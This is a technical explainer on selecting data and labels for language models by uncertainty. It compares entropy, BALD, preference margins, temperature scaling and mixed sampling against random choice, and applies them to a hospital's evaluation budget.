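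Grouping answers by meaning only partly solves this. *KA2L* (2026) does so by using semantic entropy to choose fine-tuning data. Different wordings of the same dose then count as one answer, but an apology and an explanation of the delay still add to the measured uncertainty because they mean different things, even though both can be good answers.

### Uncertainty that labels can reduce

Entropy mixes epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, with aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not. A prompt with many good answers adds to aleatoric uncertainty, as does disagreement between experts.

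Telling the two kinds apart takes more than one model. Suppose developers train several versions of a model on the same data, which together form an ensemble. If every version gives two answers 50% each, the data probably support an even split. If each version is sure of its answer but the versions disagree, the data have not settled the question, and a label would help. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) turns this into a score, which Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, write as

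$$U(x) = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\,]\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters of one version. The first term is the entropy of the versions' averaged prediction, and the second is the average of their separate entropies. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is how much the label is expected to narrow down which version is right. Nobody can calculate the entropy of billions of parameters directly, but mutual information is symmetric, so the versions' predictions are enough to calculate it.

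| Question | Predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree | All versions give 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Not yet learned | Half give 99% to 5 mg, half give 99% to 10 mg | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Versions agree | All give 99% to 5 mg | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Entropy can't distinguish the first two questions, while BALD selects only the second. The third question scores zero whether 5 mg is right or wrong, so BALD also misses confident errors that all the versions share.

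### When people disagree about the label

Entropy is hard to use for selecting preference data, because labellers often disagree about which of two responses is better. Melo and colleagues put their rate of agreement at 60% to 75%. Even a perfect prediction has an entropy of 0.673 nats if 60% of people prefer one response to the other, compared with 0.199 if 95% do. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons therefore favours those where a single labeller's choice is close to random.

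Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on reward models, which learn to predict such preferences. They trained a model with 417 million parameters on up to 4,096 labeled comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To choose each comparison, they drew 16 at random and took the one whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, which is also the one with the highest entropy. Over five runs, this did not significantly beat random choice. The model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, so overconfidence can't explain the failure.

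Gleave and Irving suspected that irreducible disagreement was obscuring the reducible part. Selecting examples by disagreement within an ensemble should have solved that, but it did no better. To find out why, they trained a model on all the human comparisons and used it to generate the labels, so that they knew the true probability behind each one. The ensemble's disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.36 with its actual error. They think the models in the ensemble were too similar to disagree where they were wrong, because all of them started from the same pretrained model. A hospital that fine-tuned several copies of one language model could easily have the same problem.

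Melo and colleagues got better results with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. They also added a second term to the score:

$$U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, H(X_{\text{train}} \cup \{x\})$$

The second term measures how widely the chosen prompts are spread across the language model's internal representations, not the model's uncertainty, as the symbol might suggest. Its weight is set by $\beta$. Developers usually label examples in batches, and if 50 near-identical questions have the highest BALD scores, all 50 enter the batch, even though labelling one would resolve most of the uncertainty about the others. The added term makes prompts close to those already chosen less likely to be selected.

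This method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. Melo and colleagues blame redundant batches for part of the earlier failure. Redundancy was probably a smaller problem in that earlier work, because drawing 16 new comparisons for each label already spreads the selection out. The savings come from combining uncertainty with diversity, so they are not evidence that uncertainty alone would work.

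### Entropy against a preference margin

Reward models predict a choice between two responses. Muldrew and colleagues instead tested entropy on models that write the responses, using the sampled estimate of sequence entropy described earlier. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO) and added 128 labelled pairs in each round. One task was to complete a positive film review from its first 8 to 16 tokens (IMDB), and the other was to summarise a Reddit post (TLDR).

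They compared entropy with a second score, the preference margin:

$$\left|\hat r(x, y_1) - \hat r(x, y_2)\right|, \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ measures how much training raised the probability of an answer relative to the starting model $\theta_0$. A large margin means the model has learned to strongly favour one of the two answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's (IMDB) or to a human summary (TLDR), averaged over nine runs.

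| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| IMDB, 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| IMDB, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| TLDR, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| TLDR, 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| TLDR, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Selecting examples by entropy alone gave results within two points of random selection, and none of the gaps is more than twice its standard error. Filtering by entropy before selecting by margin added about two points at the larger IMDB budgets but gave no consistent gain on TLDR. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

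The IMDB model was a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with extra training on film reviews. The TLDR model was an 805-million-parameter Pythia that had apparently learned to summarise from examples. Neither was a heavily tuned chat model, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, although the preference training may have sharpened their probabilities somewhat. The variety of good answers is a better explanation, at least for the reviews. After the first ten words of a film review, almost any enthusiastic continuation will do, so entropy mostly measures how many ways the review could continue.

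The margin worked although it selects pairs on which the model is confident, the opposite of uncertainty sampling. Muldrew and colleagues argue that such pairs are valuable because the model is sometimes confidently wrong. DPO scales each update by

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) - \hat r(x, y_{\text{preferred}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With a margin of 2, this factor is 0.88 if the judge contradicts the model and 0.12 if the judge agrees. With no margin it is always 0.5. A large margin therefore raises the average factor only if the model is wrong more than half the time. Many of the selected pairs were indeed confident errors, but there may be a second reason for the gain. A large margin could indicate that the two answers really differ in quality, which would make the judge's verdict less of a coin toss.

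### Larger models and strong priors

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, repeated the combined method, entropy followed by margin, with newer models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models generated new answers throughout training, and several reward models and members of the GPT-5 family served as judges. Active selection gave no consistent gain over random choice, which had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, each averaged over three runs.

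Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random choice, a ratio of 20.2. The extra time matters when a program supplies the labels, but much less when a hospital physician needs several minutes per comparison.

In all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, random choice beat active selection by 3 to 19 points. When GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after random choice and 49.0% after active selection, so the selected pairs had taught it nothing useful. Oh and colleagues attribute active selection's poor results to strong pretrained priors. They argue that modern models already know most of what they need, so preference training mainly adjusts style, and any broad sample of the model's own answers will do. This would make the quality of the entropy score irrelevant, but it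 would also mean that active selection and random choice should tie. Active selection did much worse, which shows that the choice of data still matters.

Oh and colleagues did not test entropy alone, so the experiment can't show which half of the method was at fault. Strong priors also can't explain why entropy alone had already failed with GPT-2 and Pythia, whose priors were much weaker.

Oh and colleagues found one possible exception. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random choice lowered its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The standard deviations were 14 to 16 points, so one or two collapsed runs out of three probably account for these averages. With a different dataset and judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both methods. Across all 27 combinations, the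 average loss exceeded 9 points six times with random choice and three times with active selection, which is weak evidence that selection protects a model from collapse.

A score that does not use entropy gives further reason to doubt that strong priors make selection pointless. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample several answers to a prompt and use a reward model to estimate the probability $p$ that people would prefer one answer to another. The score is the variance of this probability over pairs of answers:

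$$\text{PVar}(x) = \text{Var}_{y_i, y_j}\big[\,p(x; y_i, y_j)\,\big]$$

Every comparison between two of the hundred equally kind sentences about a delay is 50/50, so the variance is zero even though the entropy is 4.61 nats. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. The model therefore learns nothing from a prompt with zero variance, though high variance does not guarantee that it learns something useful.

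In their experiments, training on high-variance prompts worked better than training on random ones. With human labels from UltraFeedback, which Oh and colleagues also used, training on the top 10% of prompts by variance gave better results than training on all of them. The method needs a reward model already trained on preference labels, so it doesn't help a hospital that has no labels yet.

### Summaries and translations

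According to *ATGen* (2025), a framework for active learning in text generation, selecting examples by entropy clearly beats random selection in text classification, but in generation it brings no improvement and can make results worse. Irreducible variety would explain this difference, because a news story usually has one correct topic but many good summaries.

Uncertainty scores may also do poorly partly because they select bad data. *Active Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) reports that these scores failed to beat random choice and usually added more noise to the training set. Its own method, which selects for diversity, did beat random choice. In *Active Learning for Natural Language Generation*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2023) tested existing strategies on paraphrasing, summarising and writing questions, and found no advantage over random choice with 100 to 500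 examples. According to *Hallucination Diversity-Aware Active Learning for Text Summarization* (2024), they suggested that uncertainty is hard to measure when a task has no clearly defined correct answer.

Several researchers have therefore combined uncertainty with diversity. In *DUAL*, Giouroukis, Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2025) do this for summarization, noting that random choice often beats either criterion alone. *To Label or Not to Label* (2024) reports that combining them consistently beat random choice in translation, but the experiments added 1,000 new sentences in each of ten rounds. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) still lists noisy examples as a weakness of selecting by uncertainty alone.

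Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) examined budgets closer to the hospital's in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*. They fine-tuned three models to translate English into Afrikaans, German and Filipino. With 100 labelled sentences, six selection strategies beat random choice in only 7 of 54 comparisons. A strategy won a comparison only if all three of its runs beat all three random runs, which would happen by chance once in 20 comparisons, or about three times in 54. Average token entropy won none of its nine comparisons. BALD won three, with gains of 0.6 to 2 points on a 100-point scale. This is at most a hint that removing irreducible uncertainty from the selection score helps.

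Flores and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 100 random sets of 100 sentences and checked whether sets with higher average entropy gave better translations. The correlations were between −0.15 and 0.09. This is weak evidence about selecting the highest-entropy sentences, because averages over 100 random sentences differ very little. If the entropy scores follow a normal distribution, the 100 highest-scoring sentences out of 10,000 would have an average about 27 standard deviations above that of a typical random set, far outside the range tested.

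Their experiment on training order is more informative. They trained on each of ten random sets of 100 sentences in ten different orders. Order accounted for 53% to 90% of the variance in translation quality. If the choice of sentences had no effect, order would still account for about 91% in this calculation, because averages over ten runs vary by chance. The choice of set therefore made almost no measurable difference in the 90% case, Llama 3.1 on Filipino. It clearly mattered for Gemma 2 on German, at 53%, so a better score might have helped there.

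Another result from Flores and colleagues contradicts the basic idea of uncertainty sampling. The models generally improved most when they trained on sentences they could already translate fairly well, while the selection strategies mostly avoided the easiest ones. Wrong translations among the hard sentences could explain this, but the researchers checked the Filipino data by hand and did not find that problem.

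### Where uncertainty worked

The clearest success comes from mathematics and logic. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a small student model answer a set of questions and selected 1,000 in each round. In most of the tests, GPT-4o then wrote a new question modelled on each selected one, with a worked solution, and the student trained on these. Overall, the best score for selecting questions was the average negative log-probability of the student's own answer, which is closely related to average token entropy.

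Random selection needed 33% to 100% more data to match the best method on each of four datasets. This range slightly overstates the benefit of selection because it compares random selection with whichever method turned out best on each dataset. That method was not always the uncertainty score. On logic puzzles, for example, a reward model's score did slightly better.

All four students were instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Such models tend to be overconfident, but the students' uncertainty still ranked questions well enough to be useful. These tasks also have little irreducible uncertainty, because a mathematics problem has one correct result and a strong model wrote the solutions. The student's uncertainty about its own answer worked better than its loss on the correct answer. One possible reason is that a correct solution can have a high loss merely because the student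 would have written it differently.

Two methods designed to pick varied questions did little better than random choice, which Kessler and colleagues attribute to noise in the generated data. Selecting for diversity therefore does not reliably make up for a poor uncertainty score.

Labelled examples can also go into a model's prompt instead of its training set. Huang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Unlocking the Power of LLM Uncertainty for Active In-Context Example Selection* (2024), using one example per category on sarcasm, humour and financial sentiment. Llama 2 averaged 67.1% accuracy with examples chosen by entropy and 67.2% with random examples, while Mistral averaged 77.5% and 79.1% respectively.

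Their own method asks the model each question three times, once without a hint, once with the right label as a hint, and once with a wrong one. It selects questions the model gets right in some of these cases and wrong in others. Accuracy rose to 70.3% for Llama 2 and 81.5% for Mistral, but the hospital couldn't use the method to decide what to label, because it requires the correct labels from the start. A version without hints, which samples three answers and checks whether they agree, improved on random choice by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

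### Trials of entropy and trials of selection

Muldrew et al., Flores et al. and Huang et al. each tested entropy alone on language models, and none found a clear gain over random selection. Overconfidence explains this poorly, because entropy failed with lightly tuned models while a closely related score succeeded with fully tuned ones. The type of task explains more, since selecting by uncertainty helped on problems with one correct answer but failed on reviews, translations and human preferences. The in-context trial is a partial exception in that its questions had fixed labels, although people also disagree about sarcasm and humour.

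Other results would be a problem for any score used to select examples. If the order of training matters more than the choice of examples, or if pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs, even a perfect measure of uncertainty would help little. *Annotating Data for Fine-Tuning a Neural Ranker?* (2023) found that no selection strategy consistently beat random choice for search-ranking models, which don't generate text. The trial by Oh and colleagues belongs with these results because it tested a two-stage method, so the effect of entropy can't be separated from that of the margin.

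None of these trials selected training data with both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. Comparing the two would show directly whether instruction tuning makes entropy less useful for selecting training data. The comparison would be most informative on mathematics, where selecting by uncertainty is known to help.

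## Checking and repairing the score before spending the label budget

An entropy score that helps on one task can make estimates worse on another, so the hospital should first test its score on its own questions. It can run a pilot in which the physician checks a small random sample, for instance 50 of the 100 questions in the budget, and evaluators compare the verdicts with the scores.

The pilot labels also count toward the result, because they come from a random sample. If the score fails, the physician checks 50 more random questions, and the hospital has an ordinary random test. If it passes, a lottery picks the other 50, and evaluators average the pilot and lottery estimates with weights they fixed in advance. The pilot reduces the possible gain. If the lottery has 30% less squared error than random choice, using it for only half the labels lowers the combined estimate's squared error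 by 15%.

### Checks before any labelling

Evaluators can check the spread of the scores across the whole pool without labels. A question's importance weight is approximately the average score divided by that question's own score. Many scores of exactly zero, or some weights far above 10, are a bad sign. Exact zeros often come from truncated probabilities or from counting a few sampled answers, so evaluators should first try the full distribution at a temperature of 1. If nearly all the scores are within a factor of 1.5 of each other, the questions are sampled almost uniformly, which is harmless but gains little.

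A single number shows how much a useless score would cost:

$$C = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\right)\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{s_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of question $i$. If the scores are unrelated to the errors, the first term of the variance formula is on average $C$ times as large as with uniform sampling. In the earlier pool of 100 questions, $C$ is 1.7 when the scores are 0.05 and 0.5, and 91 when they are 0.0005 and 0.5.

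Checking whether the score varies with answer length also requires no labels. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) measured the effect of length on uncertainty scores for Llama 3.1 8B in translation, mathematics and summarization. Uncertainty calculated from the probability of the whole answer rose with length, while average token entropy fell. A strong correlation in either direction is a warning that length may be distorting the score, though hard questions may also need longer answers. One remedy is to group questions with answers of similar length and divide each score by its group's average. The change is worth keeping only if the adjusted score still separates right from wrong answers in the pilot.

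That comparison should use the physician's verdicts, not an automatic measure of overlap with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, is biased toward short answers. If the uncertainty score also depends on length, the shared bias can make the uncertainty score look better or worse than it is.

### Checks with the pilot labels

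A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the AUROC. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.70 and a fifth of the answers are wrong. By a standard approximation, the standard error is 0.10 with 50 labels and 0.07 with 100. An evaluator with 50 labels could therefore easily get an estimate anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. An estimate below about 0.6 is a good reason to keep choosing questions at random. A higher estimate justifies moderately favoring high-scored questions in the random draw, but not so strongly that low-scored ones are almost never picked.

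For the same reason, evaluators should look separately at errors among the low-scored answers. They can split the pilot at the median score and compare the error rates of the two halves. If the rates are similar, the score does not separate wrong answers from right ones. Even if none of the 25 low-scored answers is wrong, the true error rate among such questions could still be as high as 11%, which would mean more than 500 errors in half of the hospital's pool.

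When the physician marks a confident answer wrong, a second clinician should check the verdict, since mistaken labels ruined the estimate for film reviews in Berrada and colleagues' study. The second clinician should also check some confident answers marked right, because corrections to answers marked wrong can only lower the error rate.

If a surrogate supplies the scores, evaluators should run both the surrogate and the target on the pilot questions. Frequent disagreement on questions where the surrogate has low entropy is a bad sign, even before the questions are labeled. Once they have labels, evaluators can also calculate the correlation between the surrogate's score and the target's errors. With 50 labels, the standard error of that correlation is about 0.14, which is small enough to detect a strong relationship but too large to choose between two surrogates with correlations of 0.2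 and 0.3. If the correlation is near zero, evaluators can try another surrogate, use the target's own score or choose questions at random.

### Rescaling with a temperature

Temperature scaling is the usual fix for overconfidence. It uses the same formula as sampling temperature, but evaluators fit the temperature $T$ to labelled answers, usually by minimizing log loss.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that a model trained with RLHF looked very badly calibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

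Rescaling with a temperature of $T = 2.5$ lowers a confidence of 0.99 in one of two answers to 0.86, and 0.999 to 0.94. Before rescaling, a question with a confidence of 0.9 has 41 times the entropy of one with 0.999. Afterwards it has 2.7 times as much, which makes it much safer to draw questions at random with probability proportional to their entropy.

Newer models can need a similar correction. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a best temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-choice questions. But the right value depends on the questions. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took four models trained on human preferences and tested them on multiple-choice questions, including medical ones. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points.

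| Model | No correction | Temperature fitted on the same kind of questions | Temperature fitted on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 |

For two of the four models, using a temperature fitted on the wrong kind of data was worse than using none. The hospital should therefore fit $T$ on its own questions or very similar ones, although 50 labels give only a rough value. If the model's confidence is 0.99 on every two-option question and the true $T$ is 2.5, the estimate from 50 labels will usually fall between about 1.7 and 4.4.

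### What one temperature cannot do

Suppose the model gives 99% to the right dose on one question and 99% to a wrong dose on another. Scaling at $T = 2.5$ lowers both to 86%, so the wrong answer still scores no higher than the right one. As with the cubed odds earlier, scaling keeps two-option questions in the same order. It can change the order when there are more options, but the formula doesn't depend on which answers are wrong.

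*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested higher temperatures on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. They lowered Gemma-31B's calibration error but barely changed its AUROC.

In a more extreme case, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied temperature scaling to the confidence that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stated in words on MedQA's medical licensing questions. The best temperature, about 47.9, compressed stated confidences of 0.5 to 1 into a range of 0.50 to 0.62 without changing their order. A lottery based on the corrected values would be close to uniform, which is appropriate because the score contains so little information.

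Luo and colleagues also trained models to state their confidence better, and their results show that a better-calibrated model can be worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On 500 HotpotQA questions, a model trained for calibration had a calibration error of 3 points, but only 48% of its most confident tenth of answers were right. A model trained for ranking had a calibration error of 20 points, but 76% of its most confident tenth were right.

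### Mixing in uniform sampling

Evaluators can also accept that some scores are wrong and limit the damage. They give a share $\lambda$ of the selection probability to uniform sampling and the rest to the score:

$$q_i = \frac{\lambda}{N} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

If a share $\lambda$ of the sampling probability is spread evenly over all $N$ questions, each question's chance $q_i$ of being drawn is at least $\lambda/N$. When evaluators draw with replacement, no importance weight $1/(Nq_i)$ can then exceed $1/\lambda$. This cap is 2 for a half-and-half mixture and 10 for a uniform share of 10%, which is about the same limit as the floor that Berrada and colleagues used.

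The table shows results for the half-and-half mixture on the earlier pool of 100 questions with 10 errors. Uniform sampling from this pool has a variance of 0.090 per draw.

| Low and high scores | Errors with high scores | Variance, score only | Variance, half uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 and 0.5 | 4 of 10 | 0.112 | 0.081 |
| 0.0005 and 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 2.016 | 0.044 |
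| 0.0005 and 0.5 | 4 of 10 | 6.048 | 0.116 |

With scores of 0.05 and 0.5, the mixture beats uniform sampling whether the score flags 8 of the errors or only 4. It also corrects the lottery's poor performance with scores near zero when those scores flag most of the errors. In the last row, the mixture is still worse than uniform sampling, so mixing reduces the loss from a bad score but doesn't eliminate it.

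The pilot can help set $\lambda$, the share of uniform sampling. For each candidate $\lambda$, evaluators estimate the first term of the variance by averaging $\ell_i^2/(Nq_i)$ over the pilot questions, where $\ell_i$ is the loss. They then choose the $\lambda$ with the lowest average. If the pilot happens to contain no low-scored errors, the chosen $\lambda$ will be too low. With so few labels, one half is a sensible minimum.

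Li and colleagues developed a more careful version that uses an initial batch of labels to train a predictor of the model's errors. It then chooses the mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling that performs best under the worst plausible mistakes in those predictions. In tests on survey data about a presidential candidate, ordinary uncertainty-based sampling was much less precise than uniform sampling when the initial batch was small. The robust version moved towards uniform sampling and was never worse than either alternative. However, its mathematical guarantee holds only for large samples, and the result depends on how evaluators define a plausible mistake.

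Their preferred mixture is geometric, which means it multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of adding them. When the score and uniform sampling get equal weight, each example's chance of being picked is proportional to the square root of its score, the rule that made the lottery safer in the earlier example. An example with a score of zero still has no chance of being picked, so a pool with exact zeros needs the additive formula above.

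Ma and Candès (*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, 2026) use the data to determine the whole curve that converts uncertainty into a chance of selection. They used this method to estimate how the odds of an enlarged heart on chest X-rays differ between patients over and under 40. Matching the precision of their estimates without a model would take up to nearly three times as many labels. Part of this gain comes from using the model's predictions for the unlabelled scans, not from better selection. The label budgets were also 10% to 20% of the pool, whereas the hospital can label only 1%.

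### Scores from other models

If the pilot shows that the model's own entropy ranks errors poorly, neither a temperature nor a mixture will make it informative, and the hospital needs a different score.

The base version of the same model is an obvious candidate for computing the score, since it is usually better calibrated. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six models whether a given answer was true, the calibration error averaged 9.6 points for the base versions and 28.8 for the tuned versions with their chat templates. Using the base model takes one pass over each question or answer. The developer must have published the base weights, which rules out most commercial models. Better calibration doesn't guarantee a better ranking, and the base versions of the code models discussed earlier ranked their failing programs poorly.

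A model from another family may not share the target's mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the tokens of the target's answer are under a second model. On MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the target's own entropy. It also beat the target's own uncertainty scores on trivia and grade-school mathematics. The method needs no labels and only one pass of the second model per answer. It uses only the text of the target's answer, so it works when the target is a commercial model that returns no probabilities. But the hospital would have to run the target on all 10,000 questions, and unusual wording could make a correct answer look improbable.

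A small ensemble extends this idea to several models. As in the BALD example, the entropy of their averaged probabilities is high when confident models disagree. Compute grows with the number of models, and each must return probabilities or several sampled answers. The evidence for ensembles is weaker than the evidence for a single second model. Copies of one pretrained model tend to share errors, as Gleave and Irving found with reward models, so the members should come from different families.

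### Probes trained on hidden states

A model's hidden states (its internal activations) can contain information about errors that is missing from its output probabilities. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict wrong answers from these states and a few token statistics, using 512 labelled questions for training and another 128 for development. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the network's AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.713 for average token entropy and 0.753 for semantic entropy. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.903, compared with 0.798 for token entropy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the network's AUROC was only 0.025 higher than that of the best entropy score.

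Such a probe takes little compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals, and training it would take more than six times the hospital's label budget. Training on public medical questions would save the physician's time, but a probe can lose much of its accuracy on a new task. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model, with an added output, to predict whether it could answer a question. After training on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.624 on grade-school mathematics. Adding three other kinds of task to the training data raised the mathematics figure to 0.752. The hospital should therefore use the pilot to test a probe trained on public questions, as it would any other score.

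### Confidence in words and repeated answers

Asking the model how sure it is takes only a few tokens and works through any chat interface, but the percentages it states are poorly calibrated. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the calibration error averaged 60.8 points for the tuned models with chat templates and 39.3 for the base models. These figures are high partly because the models had to rate every option, including the wrong ones. Showing the answer as part of the user's message rather than as the model's own reply reduced the error by an average of 17.9 points, so this is worth doing if evaluators have no other score.

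Tied scores are another problem. When Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, models trained on human preferences mostly chose the highest ratings, while the versions from before that training used a wider range. Li and colleagues measured political bias, politeness and misinformation in texts, and found that sampling by GPT-4o's stated confidence often led to very imprecise estimates. Their robust mixture largely prevented this.

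Agreement among repeated answers is a better guide to correctness. Luo and colleagues compared three scores for one Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained with verifiable rewards. On two versions of HotpotQA, the highest-scoring tenth of answers were right 45.5% of the time when ranked by stated confidence, 56.0% by average token log-probability, and 78.5% by agreement among eight answers. On six other sets of questions, the figures were 52.6%, 49.7% and 71.8%. Agreement can also be measured without access to probabilities, but the hospital would have to generate 80,000 answers, and errors that the model repeats every time would still score highly.

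### Label smoothing during tuning

Developers who tune their own model can try to prevent overconfidence with label smoothing, which slightly lowers the training targets. Huang and colleagues found that it reduced calibration error on MMLU in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with almost no change in accuracy. The benefit was much smaller in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models than in the 8-billion-parameter one.

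Jin, Wang and colleagues got less favourable results with label smoothing. After they used it to tune four models on multiple-choice questions, average accuracy on five general benchmarks fell by 14 to 16 points. When they trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the calibration error was between 30 and 100 points. Their models had already gone through preference training, whereas Huang and colleagues started from pretrained models, which may explain part of the difference.

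Label smoothing has a more basic limitation in active testing, because it changes the target model's training and the hospital would no longer be testing the model it planned to use. The hospital could train a surrogate with label smoothing instead, but using an existing base model would be simpler.

### Matching the method to the situation

The half-and-half mixture in this table is a cautious default for budgets of about 100 labels.

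| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| Too few labels for a pilot of about 50 | Random choice |
| Pilot AUROC below about 0.6, or similar error rates among low and high scores | Random choice, or a different score with a new check |
| Useful ranking, but some scores near zero | Half score, half uniform |
| Useful ranking, but severe overconfidence | Temperature fitted on similar questions, then half uniform |
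| Surrogate often confident where the target disagrees | Surrogate from another family, or the target's own score |
| No probabilities from the target | A second model reading the answers, or agreement among repeated answers, then half uniform |
| Open weights and 500 or more similar labelled questions | Probe on hidden states, then half uniform |
| Training data for writing, translation or human preferences | Random choice, unless a trial on the same task favours another method |
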